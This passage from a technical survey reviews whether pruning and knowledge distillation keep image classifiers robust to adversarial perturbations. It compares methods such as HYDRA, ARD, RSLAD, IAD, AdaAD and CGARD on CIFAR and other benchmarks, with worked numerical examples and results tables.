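The S2AP paper also includes what Piras and colleagues believe is the first adversarial pruning of a transformer. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and used HYDRA to prune every linear layer except the last. They didn't use HARP because its method for deciding how much of each layer to keep would have needed a redesign. Robust accuracy was 26.45% with 20% of the weights removed and 24.71% with 50% removed. S2AP added 1.0 to 1.4 points. Based on the dimensions given, the transformer's main layers have about 14 million weights, so the half-pruned version keeps about seven million. A ResNet-18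 with 112,000 weights is far more robust, but this gap reflects the difficulty of training transformers on a small data set more than the effect of pruning.

### Does pruning by itself make a network more robust?

Several papers make the stronger claim that removing weights increases robustness even if the network never sees an attacked image. If so, pruning a model to fit a small device would also make it more robust, without adversarial training. Neither HYDRA's success on an ordinarily trained network nor the reduced overfitting in sparse adversarial training supports this claim, because both used attacked images.

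The evidence conflicts on whether pruning reduces robustness. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* cites one study in which heavy magnitude pruning substantially reduced robustness and two in which sparsity improved it. It suggests that the outcome depends on what is pruned, when, by which criterion and with what kind of training. The strength of the attack matters at least as much as these factors.

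In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) proposed pruning as a defence in its own right. They trained networks on clean images, removed filters or whole layers, and fine-tuned on clean images again. They reasoned that excess capacity makes networks vulnerable and that pruning regularises them. On CIFAR-10, removing filters from a 56-layer ResNet raised its accuracy under the one-step gradient-sign attack by 3.68 points, and removing layers raised it by 3.20. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. MobileNetV2 gained between 0.64 and 1.44 points, but VGG-16 lost 2.21.

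These changes are small and were measured under a weak attack. Robustness to one-step attacks can vanish under PGD, as it did in experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues. Jordao and Pedrini saw larger gains when they attacked the pruned network with images made for the unpruned one, but those gains only show that such images don't transfer perfectly. An attacker who has the pruned network would use it to make the images.

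*Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* by Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) is a more careful test. They combined four architectures, nine pruning methods, seven sizes and three kinds of attack, and always attacked the pruned network itself. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, pruned by removing the smallest weights across the whole network.

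| Weights kept | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.25/255 | PGD, budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.57% | 68.52% | 34.77% |
| 1/2 | 86.21% | 69.53% | 37.73% |
| 1/4 | 86.58% | 69.53% | 34.69% |
| 1/8 | 86.82% | 67.89% | 25.78% |
| 1/16 | 86.01% | 62.66% | 15.78% |

Removing half the weights helped a little. At the larger budget, the gain was three points, or about eight of the 256 test images, averaged over five training runs. Removing 15 out of 16 weights cut robust accuracy by more than half but left clean accuracy higher than before pruning, so checking only clean accuracy would not have revealed the loss.

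Even the largest of these budgets is only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. Merkle and colleagues chose their budgets so that the strongest attack would fool the unpruned network on more than half the images. A budget of 1/255 is enough to do this to an ordinarily trained network. They found larger gains against an ℓ2 attack, where some filter-pruned networks were more robust than the original even when much smaller. They suggest that mild pruning mostly removes the parts of a network that respond to regions with little training data, which attackers exploit, but they also state that pruning is not a defence mechanism.

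*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) reports the most striking gains. Its method is meant for networks that must work on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches after training on photographs and paintings. It keeps the trained weights fixed and learns a mask that determines which ones to remove. For each weight, it compares the gradients from the different kinds of training images. If they have opposite signs, the weight probably encodes something specific to one kind, and the method is more likely to remove it.

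A ResNet-50 was attacked with PGD after 80% of its weights were removed. The table shows accuracy on PACS, a data set with four kinds of images, one of which is left out of training.

| Budget | Familiar kinds, dense | Familiar kinds, sparse | Unfamiliar kind, dense | Unfamiliar kind, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 81.04% | 91.37% | 61.67% | 75.87% |
| 1/255 | 64.98% | 84.98% | 46.12% | 65.00% |
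| 2/255 | 35.52% | 69.32% | 24.38% | 46.24% |
| 4/255 | 15.67% | 40.67% | 11.69% | 21.85% |
| 8/255 | 5.66% | 12.41% | 4.44% | 4.06% |

The 34-point gain at 2/255 is far larger than any gain in the 2021 studies. At 8/255 the gain almost disappears, and neither network is usefully robust. On OfficeHome, a harder data set, the gain on familiar images peaked at about 15 points and shrank to 1.6 at the largest budget.

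Sazdar and colleagues ran PGD for only five steps at the two smallest perturbation budgets and ten at the others, and they did not use AutoAttack. Learning the mask could have changed the scale of the network's outputs, which Croce and Hein showed can make PGD fail. Testing with AutoAttack would settle whether this happened. Sazdar and colleagues also attacked only the dense network and this one sparse network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of which weights were removed. They suspect that the weights they remove are also the ones attackers exploit, but they acknowledge that disagreement between kinds of images is different from sensitivity to small alterations.

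### A guarantee from reinforcement learning

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, offer a proof. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The attacker alters what the agent observes, by at most ε, but not the situation itself. For an agent whose network has fixed weights, they proved that

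loss of total reward under attack ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

Here c depends on how random the agent's actions are, and α = 2·(1 + γ/(1−γ)²)·R, where R is the largest reward in a single step and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. L̃ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. With ReLU activations, it is the product over all layers of

min{ ‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞) }

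where ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖∞ are the largest column and row sums of absolute weights. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these, so pruning can only lower the bound.

But pruning can lower the bound on the damage without reducing the damage itself. For example, a layer with the weight matrix [1, 1; 1, −1] stretches every input by exactly √2, or about 1.41. If pruning removes the −1, the layer's contribution to L̃ falls from 2 to 1.73, which improves the guarantee. But the layer becomes more sensitive, and the largest factor by which it can stretch an input rises to 1.62, because the removed weight had been cancelling part of the effect of the others.

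The guarantee is also very loose, as Pedley and colleagues warn. With a common discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800·R, although the total reward can't vary by more than 200·R. For the attack budget of 0.075 that they used on one task, the bound is tighter than this 200·R limit only if c·L̃ is below about 0.13. If the agent's actions have a standard deviation of 1, L̃ would have to be below 0.34, and a product of such norms over several layers is usually much larger.

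The bound covers only the difference between performance with and without an attack. An agent with no weights left ignores its observations, so no attacker can mislead it, but it can't do its task either. A second theorem therefore adds a term for the performance lost to pruning, which grows with the size of the removed weights. Most pruning methods also rely on fine-tuning afterward, which can enlarge the remaining weights and cancel the improvement.

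Pedley and colleagues pruned small, fully connected networks that control simulated robots during training. The best balance between ordinary and robust performance came with 30% to 50% of the weights removed for a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, and 50% to 70% for a running robot called HalfCheetah. At these points, reward under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of an unpruned network with robust training. The gains were weaker and less consistent against an attack aimed at the agent's estimate of future reward. On the walker, robustness rose, then collapsed once pruning had removed more than half the weights.

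## Distilling robustness into a smaller network

Pruning keeps the dense network's architecture, while distillation lets engineers choose a different one for the small network. For example, a WideResNet-34-10 can be distilled into a MobileNetV2 with a twentieth as many parameters. Robust distillation methods differ in how they attack the student during training, what output they train it to give, and whether they run the teacher on the clean or the attacked image.

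### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016 as a defence for ordinary networks, not as a way to shrink robust ones. The student was the same size as its teacher. Both were trained on clean images at a high temperature, and the student was run at temperature 1 after training. A network trained at temperature 20 must produce a score gap of 80 to reach the confidence that normally takes a gap of 4. At temperature 1, a gap that large leaves gradient-based attacks almost no gradient to follow, just as rescaling a network's outputs does.

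Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with stronger attacks, as Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. Goldblum's team also distilled an ordinary ResNet-18 into ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 students at temperature 30. The students had clean accuracies of 94.92% and 93.53%, close to the teacher's 94.75%, but all three networks scored 0% under 20-step PGD.

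### What a student learns from clean images alone

Goldblum and colleagues then switched to adversarially trained teachers but still trained the students only on clean images. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Data set | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, PGD training | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% / 40.13% |
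| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, PGD training | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, PGD training | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.60% / 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10, PGD training | 59.90% / 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% / 1.30% |

Students distilled from the ResNet-18 retained most of its robustness, even though they were trained without attacked images. However, using a more robust teacher doesn't always help. The WideResNets were more robust than the ResNet-18 but transferred much less robustness to their students.

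Training on clean images constrains the student's output only at those images, so the output can vary freely between them. The student distilled from the PGD-trained WideResNet was eight percentage points more accurate on clean images than its teacher, which suggests it learned much the same function as an ordinary network. The teacher may have fitted its training images so closely that its soft labels were almost hard labels.

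Mixing the true labels into the loss also removed much of the robustness the student inherited from its teacher. When the labels had 1% of the weight, the robust accuracy of the MobileNetV2 student distilled from the ResNet-18 fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 5%, it fell to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose to 91.58%.

### ARD: attacking the student

To get robust students more reliably, Goldblum and colleagues added an attack to the training and called the method adversarially robust distillation (ARD). In the formulas below, x is the clean image, x′ the attacked one and y the correct label. S and T are the student's and teacher's output probabilities, and τ is the temperature. Papers differ on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, and here the teacher's always comes first.

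ARD attacks the student exactly as ordinary adversarial training does:

x′ maximises CE( y, S(x′) )

The student then learns to reproduce, on the attacked image, the teacher's output for the clean one:

α · τ² · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) ) + (1 − α) · CE( y, S(x) )

In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments α was 1, which removes the second term.

Suppose an image shows a cat and there are three classes. The networks give these probabilities:

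| Output | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher on the clean image, T(x) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Teacher on the attacked image, T(x′) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Student on the clean image, S(x) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Student on the attacked image, S(x′) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The attack has made the student predict "dog". Adversarial training would give a loss of −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. With α and τ both 1, ARD's loss is 0.70·ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.25·ln(0.25/0.55) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.05), or about 0.19.

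On CIFAR-10, ARD with a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 as teacher gave MobileNetV2 a robust accuracy of 50.42% under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.90% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a PGD-trained teacher raised MobileNetV2's robust accuracy from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%. With an ordinary, non-robust ResNet-18 as teacher, the student still reached 44.61% on CIFAR-10. Most of the student's robustness therefore comes from the attacks used during training, and a robust teacher adds a few points.

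### Why soft labels help a small network

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, proved that for a fixed attacked image, matching the teacher by KL divergence is the same as adversarial training with soft labels. At temperature 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for class i is

Sᵢ(x′) − Tᵢ(x)

In the cat example, this gives gradients of −0.30 for cat, +0.30 for dog and 0 for truck. A training step moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the cat score and lowers the dog score. With the hard label, the gradients would be −0.60, +0.55 and +0.05. Training on the hard label keeps pushing the student toward "cat" until it is completely certain everywhere within the budget, while training on the soft label stops pushing at 70%.

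The soft label also requires a less steep function. Probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.25 for dog correspond to a score gap of ln(0.70/0.25), or about 1.0, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 correspond to a gap of 4.6. If a nearby dog image has the same probabilities swapped, the gap has to change by 2.1 between the two images for the soft labels and by 9.2 for the nearly hard ones. This difference matters most for a small network. The law of robustness still limits how smooth the student can be, but the teacher's soft labels are easier to fit.

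The labels must also come from a robust network, as Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of soft labels and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training with hard labels gave 45.83%, while soft labels from an ordinary teacher gave only 42.87%. A fixed smoothing of the correct labels gave 47.88%, and labels from a robust teacher gave 51.49%. Softness alone accounts for about two of the 5.7 points that the robust teacher's labels gained over hard labels.

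### RSLAD: soft labels inside the attack

ARD still uses the hard label to find the attacked image. Zi and colleagues replaced it there too, in a method called robust soft label adversarial distillation, or RSLAD. The attack looks for the image on which the student departs furthest from the teacher's clean answer:

x′ maximises KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) )

The student learns from the same soft label on both images:

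(1 − α) · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x) ) + α · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) )

In the cat example, the two KL terms are about 0.02 and 0.19.

RSLAD's attack can choose a different image from an attack that uses the hard label. Suppose that one alteration makes the student output 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, as before, and another makes it output 0.42, 0.10 and 0.48. The hard-label attack chooses the first because it leaves less probability for "cat". RSLAD's attack chooses the second because the teacher assigns much less probability to "truck" than to "dog", so the divergence is 0.47 instead of 0.19. Training therefore concentrates on the mistakes that diverge most from the teacher's output.

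Zi and colleagues also tested the two changes separately, again on ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. ARD reached 49.70% when trained for as long as RSLAD. Changing only the attack gave 50.35%, changing only the loss gave 49.94%, and changing both gave 51.49%.

### IAD: checking the teacher on the attacked image

A robust teacher has trained on attacks against itself, not against the student. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that as the student's training went on, the teacher correctly classified fewer of the images altered to fool the student. Their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), makes the student rely partly on its own output for the clean image when the teacher does badly.

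The attack is the same as in ARD. The main version of the loss, without the optional term for the true label, is

KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) ) + (1 − w) · KL( S(x) ‖ S(x′) ), with w = T_y(x′)^β

T_y(x′) is the probability that the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked image. IAD therefore runs the teacher on the clean image to get the target and on the attacked image to get the weight. The second term resembles the one in TRADES and trains the student to give similar outputs on both images.

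With β = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, the weight w changes slowly. In the cat example it is 0.55^0.1, or 0.94, so the second term has a weight of only 0.06. Even if the teacher gave the correct class a probability of 1%, that weight would rise only to 0.37. This version never reduces the weight on the teacher's term. When Zhu and colleagues reduced it, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.14% to 51.77%.

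The gains over ARD were small. With a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student on CIFAR-10, IAD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.05% to 48.66% when the teacher was trained with PGD, and from 49.92% to 50.17% when it was trained with TRADES. Giving the second term a constant weight of 4 seemed to help much more under PGD, where accuracy rose to 55.78%, but accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose only from 50.74% to 51.29%, and clean accuracy fell by almost five points.

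### AdaAD: running the teacher at the attacked point

ARD and RSLAD train the student to give one fixed answer everywhere within the budget. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, argue that this makes the student too smooth and costs accuracy. An altered photograph of a cat may really look a little more like a dog, and a good teacher's probabilities will reflect that. Their method, AdaAD, runs both networks on the same altered image and searches for the one on which they disagree most:

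x′ maximises KL( T(x′) ‖ S(x′) )

The student then minimises the same quantity. (An optional term matches the two networks on clean images, but it was not used in the main experiments.) In the cat example, the loss is 0.05, a quarter of ARD's, because the teacher has also become less sure of "cat". However, the loss is zero when an alteration misleads both networks equally, so a variant called AdaIAD adds IAD's check on the teacher.

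Because the attack targets disagreement instead of errors, it can search further from the clean image. Huang, Chen and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 while still testing at 8/255. The ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, above the teacher's 51.79%, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. With a more robust teacher, the student reached 54.23% under AutoAttack. Every other method fell below 40% at the same training budget.

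Running the teacher on the attacked image does not help by itself. When Goldblum and colleagues tried it in ARD, both clean and robust accuracy fell. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, kept AdaAD's loss but used ordinary PGD attacks on the student, and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 dropped from 28.06% to 25.62%. The benefit seems to come from also searching for the point where the teacher's and student's outputs differ most.

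A related method, AKD, generates attacked images with the ordinary attack and trains the student to match a mixture of the true label and the teacher's output on those images. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that increasing the teacher's share of the mixture makes the student more robust but less accurate.

### IGDM: matching input gradients

Two networks can agree on an image but react differently when it changes. Lee, Cho and Kim therefore train the student to match the teacher's input gradient, which measures how fast each score changes with each pixel. Their method, IGDM, is an extra term for the loss of any other method:

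α · D( t(x+δ) − t(x−δ), s(x+δ) − s(x−δ) )

t and s are the teacher's and student's logits, δ is the alteration that the other method's attack found, and D is a measure of difference such as KL divergence. The method runs the teacher on both the attacked image, x + δ, and its opposite, x − δ. If the logits change almost linearly over this short distance, the difference between each network's logits for the two images is about twice its gradient times δ. Minimising the term for many alterations therefore makes the two networks' gradients more similar.

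In the cat example, the student's cat score is 0.54 higher than its dog score on the clean image and 0.32 lower on the attacked one. If the change is linear, the cat score leads by 1.40 at x − δ, so the lead falls by 1.71 between x − δ and x + δ. The teacher's lead falls by 1.42. IGDM therefore trains the student to be less sensitive in this direction, but not completely insensitive.

The linear approximation works well for robust networks. With random noise of up to 8/255, the nonlinear part made up only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output of three robust teachers. On CIFAR-100, computing the gradients and matching them directly raised ARD's accuracy under AutoAttack only from 24.77% to 25.33% at best, while IGDM raised it to 28.79%. Replacing the teacher's difference with zero, which just trains the student to be smooth, gave no more than 25.98%, so the teacher's gradient carries useful information.

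Adding IGDM to AdaAD raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.06% to 30.32% on CIFAR-100, and by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 with a different teacher. The results call for some caution because in most of the CIFAR-100 rows for ResNet-18, accuracy under the one-step attack is exactly 4.00 points higher than under PGD, a pattern that real measurements are very unlikely to produce.

### One teacher for accuracy and one for robustness

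Robust teachers are less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks, and so are their students. Some methods therefore add a second teacher with ordinary training. In AKD², which Zhu and colleagues used as a baseline, the student learns from the true label and both teachers' outputs, all on the attacked image. A ResNet-18 student had 82.66% clean accuracy and 51.72% accuracy under PGD with only the robust teacher, 84.30% and 50.67% with only the ordinary one, and 83.52% and 51.36% with both. Adding the ordinary teacher to the robust one thus raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under PGD.

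Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, give each teacher the kind of image it handles best. Leaving out a term that matches the networks' internal features, the student minimises

(1 − α) · CE( T_clean(x), S(x) ) + α · CE( T_robust(x′), S(x′) )

with α = 0.9. Compared with a similar method that uses only the robust teacher, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.25% to 84.02%, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed almost the same, at 51.89% instead of 51.81%. This version also learned from both teachers' internal features.

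The method works less well for small students. Takahashi and colleagues tried students with between 1 million and 21 million parameters, and the smallest were more robust with a single teacher. The reason may be that the two teachers set conflicting targets. Suppose the ordinary teacher gives the clean cat image probabilities of 0.98 for cat and 0.02 for dog, while the robust one gives the attacked image 0.55 and 0.40. The gap between the student's cat and dog scores then has to fall from 3.9 to 0.3 within the attack budget. With the robust teacher alone, it would fall only from 1.0 to 0.3, so the student's function could be about a fifth as steep.

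### CGARD: images that favour the teacher

In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a single robust teacher but search for two altered images at once. One, x′, is difficult for the student. The other, x″, is at least as easy for the teacher as the clean image. Their method, CGARD, looks for the pair that

maximises ½·KL( T(x″) ‖ S(x′) ) + ½·KL( S(x′) ‖ T(x″) ), subject to CE( y, T(x″) ) ≤ CE( y, T(x) )

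Both images must stay within the budget. The search takes ten steps, and whenever a step breaks the condition on x″, the program resets x″ to the clean image. The student then minimises

(1 − α) · KL( T(x″) ‖ S(x′) ) + α · KL( T(x′) ‖ S(x′) )

with α = 0.7. Both terms concern the student's output on x′, so together they have the same gradient as a single soft label that mixes the two teacher outputs. If the teacher gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04 on the favourable cat image, the mixed label is about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.05. It is more confident than AdaAD's target but less confident than ARD's.

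Li, Liu and colleagues justify the favourable image with a bound. If the teacher's scores have Lipschitz constant L and it gives the correct class a probability p above one half, an attacker has to move the image by at least ln(p/(1−p)) / (2L) to change the teacher's answer. Raising p from 0.70 to 0.80 increases this minimum by more than 60%. The bound covers only the teacher's robustness around x″, so it motivates the method but doesn't prove that it makes the student robust.

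In a test on ResNet-18, training with either loss term alone gave about 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and training with both gave 52.46%. Choosing the favourable image first and keeping it fixed while searching for x′ gave 51.01%.

### Results for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2

Li, Liu and colleagues also reran earlier methods with the same robust WideResNet-34-10 as teacher. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The first three rows show results for the small network trained adversarially without a teacher. Squeeze training, which also produced the teacher, combines difficult and easy altered images. PeerAiD adds a specialised peer network as a tutor.

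| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.50% / 48.04% | 79.99% / 45.11% | 57.52% / 24.68% | 56.00% / 23.25% |
| TRADES | 82.78% / 47.63% | 80.98% / 46.51% | 56.32% / 22.69% | 56.82% / 23.18% |
| Squeeze training | 83.43% / 50.01% | 80.05% / 47.12% | 55.75% / 26.04% | 54.53% / 24.64% |
| ARD | 83.29% / 50.01% | 81.80% / 48.67% | 58.44% / 26.42% | 57.25% / 26.02% |
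| RSLAD | 82.98% / 51.49% | 83.11% / 50.28% | 56.55% / 28.00% | 56.78% / 26.94% |
| IAD | 82.84% / 50.10% | 81.44% / 48.06% | 57.82% / 26.80% | 57.41% / 26.36% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% / 52.02% | 83.86% / 49.95% | 58.91% / 27.80% | 57.95% / 25.55% |
| PeerAiD | 82.63% / 50.25% | 82.12% / 48.76% | 56.76% / 27.97% | 56.67% / 26.92% |
| CGARD | 82.96% / 52.46% | 82.19% / 50.86% | 56.93% / 28.49% | 56.79% / 27.66% |

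Every distillation method beats PGD training and TRADES in robust accuracy for both networks and both data sets, by roughly 1.5 to 4.5 points over the better of the two. Squeeze training is a stronger baseline and makes ResNet-18 exactly as robust as ARD does on CIFAR-10, so part of the apparent gain from distillation comes from comparing it with older training methods. The best students still gain 2.5 to 3.7 points over squeeze training. CGARD's ResNet-18 comes within two points of the teacher's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (54.33%) and within one point on CIFAR-100 (29.19%).

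The ranking among distillation methods is less certain. AdaAD ranks second for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but last for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, where the student has the least capacity for the task. CGARD ranks first in every comparison, but only by 0.4 to 0.7 points over the next best method, and it loses about a point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Results for the same method can differ by more than that between papers. With the same type of student and a published WideResNet-34-20 as teacher, Huang, Chen and colleagues measured 51.37% for AdaAD on CIFAR-10, while Lee, Cho and Kim measured 52.47%. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) lists 52.43%.

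Distillation can also do worse than adversarial training. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a ResNet-56 to teach a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ARD reached 45.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.63% for PGD training. The standard CIFAR version of ResNet-56 has fewer than a million parameters, so the teacher was probably much smaller than the student. Their own method, DARD, uses a modified attack and reached 47.75%.

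### Distillation for certified robustness

These figures are only upper limits on robustness. Certified training instead aims for networks whose robustness a program can prove for individual images. One common tool is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network in place of a single image. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

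The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores connections between units. If two units both output a, their difference is always zero, but the method allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Training only on such bounds gives networks that are easy to certify but less accurate. The method of Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT, combines them with distillation:

(1 − α) · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) ) + α · CE( y, worst-case scores from the intervals )

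The first term is ARD's main term at temperature 1, and x′ comes from running PGD on the student. The bounds don't depend on the teacher, so its mistakes cannot invalidate a certificate. AD-CERT reached the best certified accuracy on several benchmarks. In a direct comparison, matching the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than matching its internal features. However, the teacher and student have the same architecture, so these experiments show that distillation can improve training, but not yet that it can shrink certified networks.

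### The cost of running the teacher

Distillation doesn't change the resources needed to run the finished student, but it can make training much slower. ARD and RSLAD need only one teacher output per clean image and no gradient through the teacher. On a single graphics card, Goldblum and colleagues trained a MobileNetV2 in 41.06 hours with ARD, 41.09 hours with ordinary adversarial training, and 5.13 hours with distillation on clean images alone. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, IAD took about 17% longer per epoch than ARD.

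AdaAD takes far more computation because every attack step runs the large teacher forward and backward. Lee, Cho and Kim measured 10.62 minutes per epoch for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.26 when the attack used only the student. Over 200 epochs, that would be about 35 hours instead of 7.5. Memory use also more than doubled, from 2.1 to 4.7 GB. Adding IGDM but keeping the teacher out of the attack took 3.36 minutes per epoch, less than a third of full AdaAD's time, and gave 29.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 28.06% for full AdaAD.

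Goldblum and colleagues also made a fast version of ARD, which uses each batch several times in a row and computes the gradients for the image and the weights in the same pass. Training took 5.15 hours, about the same as clean distillation, and gave MobileNetV2 an accuracy of 37.07% under PGD. The same fast method without a teacher gave 23.13%, while full ARD reached 50.42%.

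## Why a more robust teacher can produce a weaker student

Making the teacher more robust helps the student only up to a point, beyond which the student can even end up less robust than a network trained without a teacher. Zi and colleagues noticed this in 2021 when they used RSLAD to distil six teachers into the same ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
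|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 50.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 50.80% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.86% | 50.49% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% |

The two largest teachers were about four points more robust than the WideResNet-34-10, but their students were at least a point less robust than its student. Zi and colleagues called this robust saturation and suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for a small student to learn from. The evidence for that explanation is weak. The students differed by only 1.2 points, and the two largest teachers came from another research group, so they differed in training as well as size.

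### Fifteen teachers for one student

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, by Lee and Chung, repeats the comparison with 15 published teachers and six distillation methods. The student is again a ResNet-18, and its robust accuracy in the table is the average over the six methods. The student reached 46.46% robust accuracy when trained with TRADES and no teacher.

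| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 43.17% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 71.59% | 46.51% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 70.69% | 46.40% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 67.73% | 48.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.20% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 42.05% |
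| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 61.55% | 41.81% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53% | 48.50% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 51.87% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.37% |

The student trained with the most robust teacher scored 3.3 points lower than a student trained with no teacher. The best students came from one of the least robust teachers. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between the teacher's robust accuracy and the student's is about −0.3.

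Teacher size doesn't explain the differences either. Four of the teachers are WideResNet-28-10s, and their students score between 41.81% and 48.50%. Even the ResNet-18 teacher, which is no larger than the student, produced a weaker student than training without a teacher.

### Attacks that fool the student but not the teacher

Lee and Chung looked instead at how the teacher reacts to images that an attacker has altered to fool the student. Call such an image x_S, and call the image altered to fool the teacher x_T. The training image x is a transferable adversarial sample if

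KL( T(x_S) ‖ T(x) ) ≥ KL( T(x_S) ‖ T(x_T) )

In words, when the teacher is given the image that attacks the student, its output must be at least as close to its output under the worst attack on the teacher as to its output on the clean image. The table applies this condition to two invented teachers and a picture of a cat, with probabilities in the order cat, dog, truck.

| Quantity | Cautious teacher | Confident teacher |
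|---|---|---|
| Output on the clean image, T(x) | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Output on the student's attacked image, T(x_S) | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Output on the teacher's attacked image, T(x_T) | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.38, 0.02 |
| Divergence from T(x) | 0.055 | 0.008 |
| Divergence from T(x_T) | 0.021 | 0.340 |

The image is transferable for the less confident teacher but not for the confident one, whose output barely changes under the attack on the student. The confident teacher's soft label is therefore almost a hard label. If most training images are like this, distillation becomes similar to PGD training and has the same tendency towards robust overfitting.

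To measure this, Lee and Chung trained students on different random halves of the data, attacked each student, and calculated how far its predictions were from the students' average. If this "adversarial variance" is high, the student's predictions under attack depend heavily on which images it trained on. The table shows four teachers, with RSLAD as the distillation method. The last column shows how many points the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from its best epoch to the end of training.

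| Teacher and its robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable images | Adversarial variance | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% | 0.027 | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-94-16, 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% | 0.083 | 5.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% | 0.306 | 7.01 |

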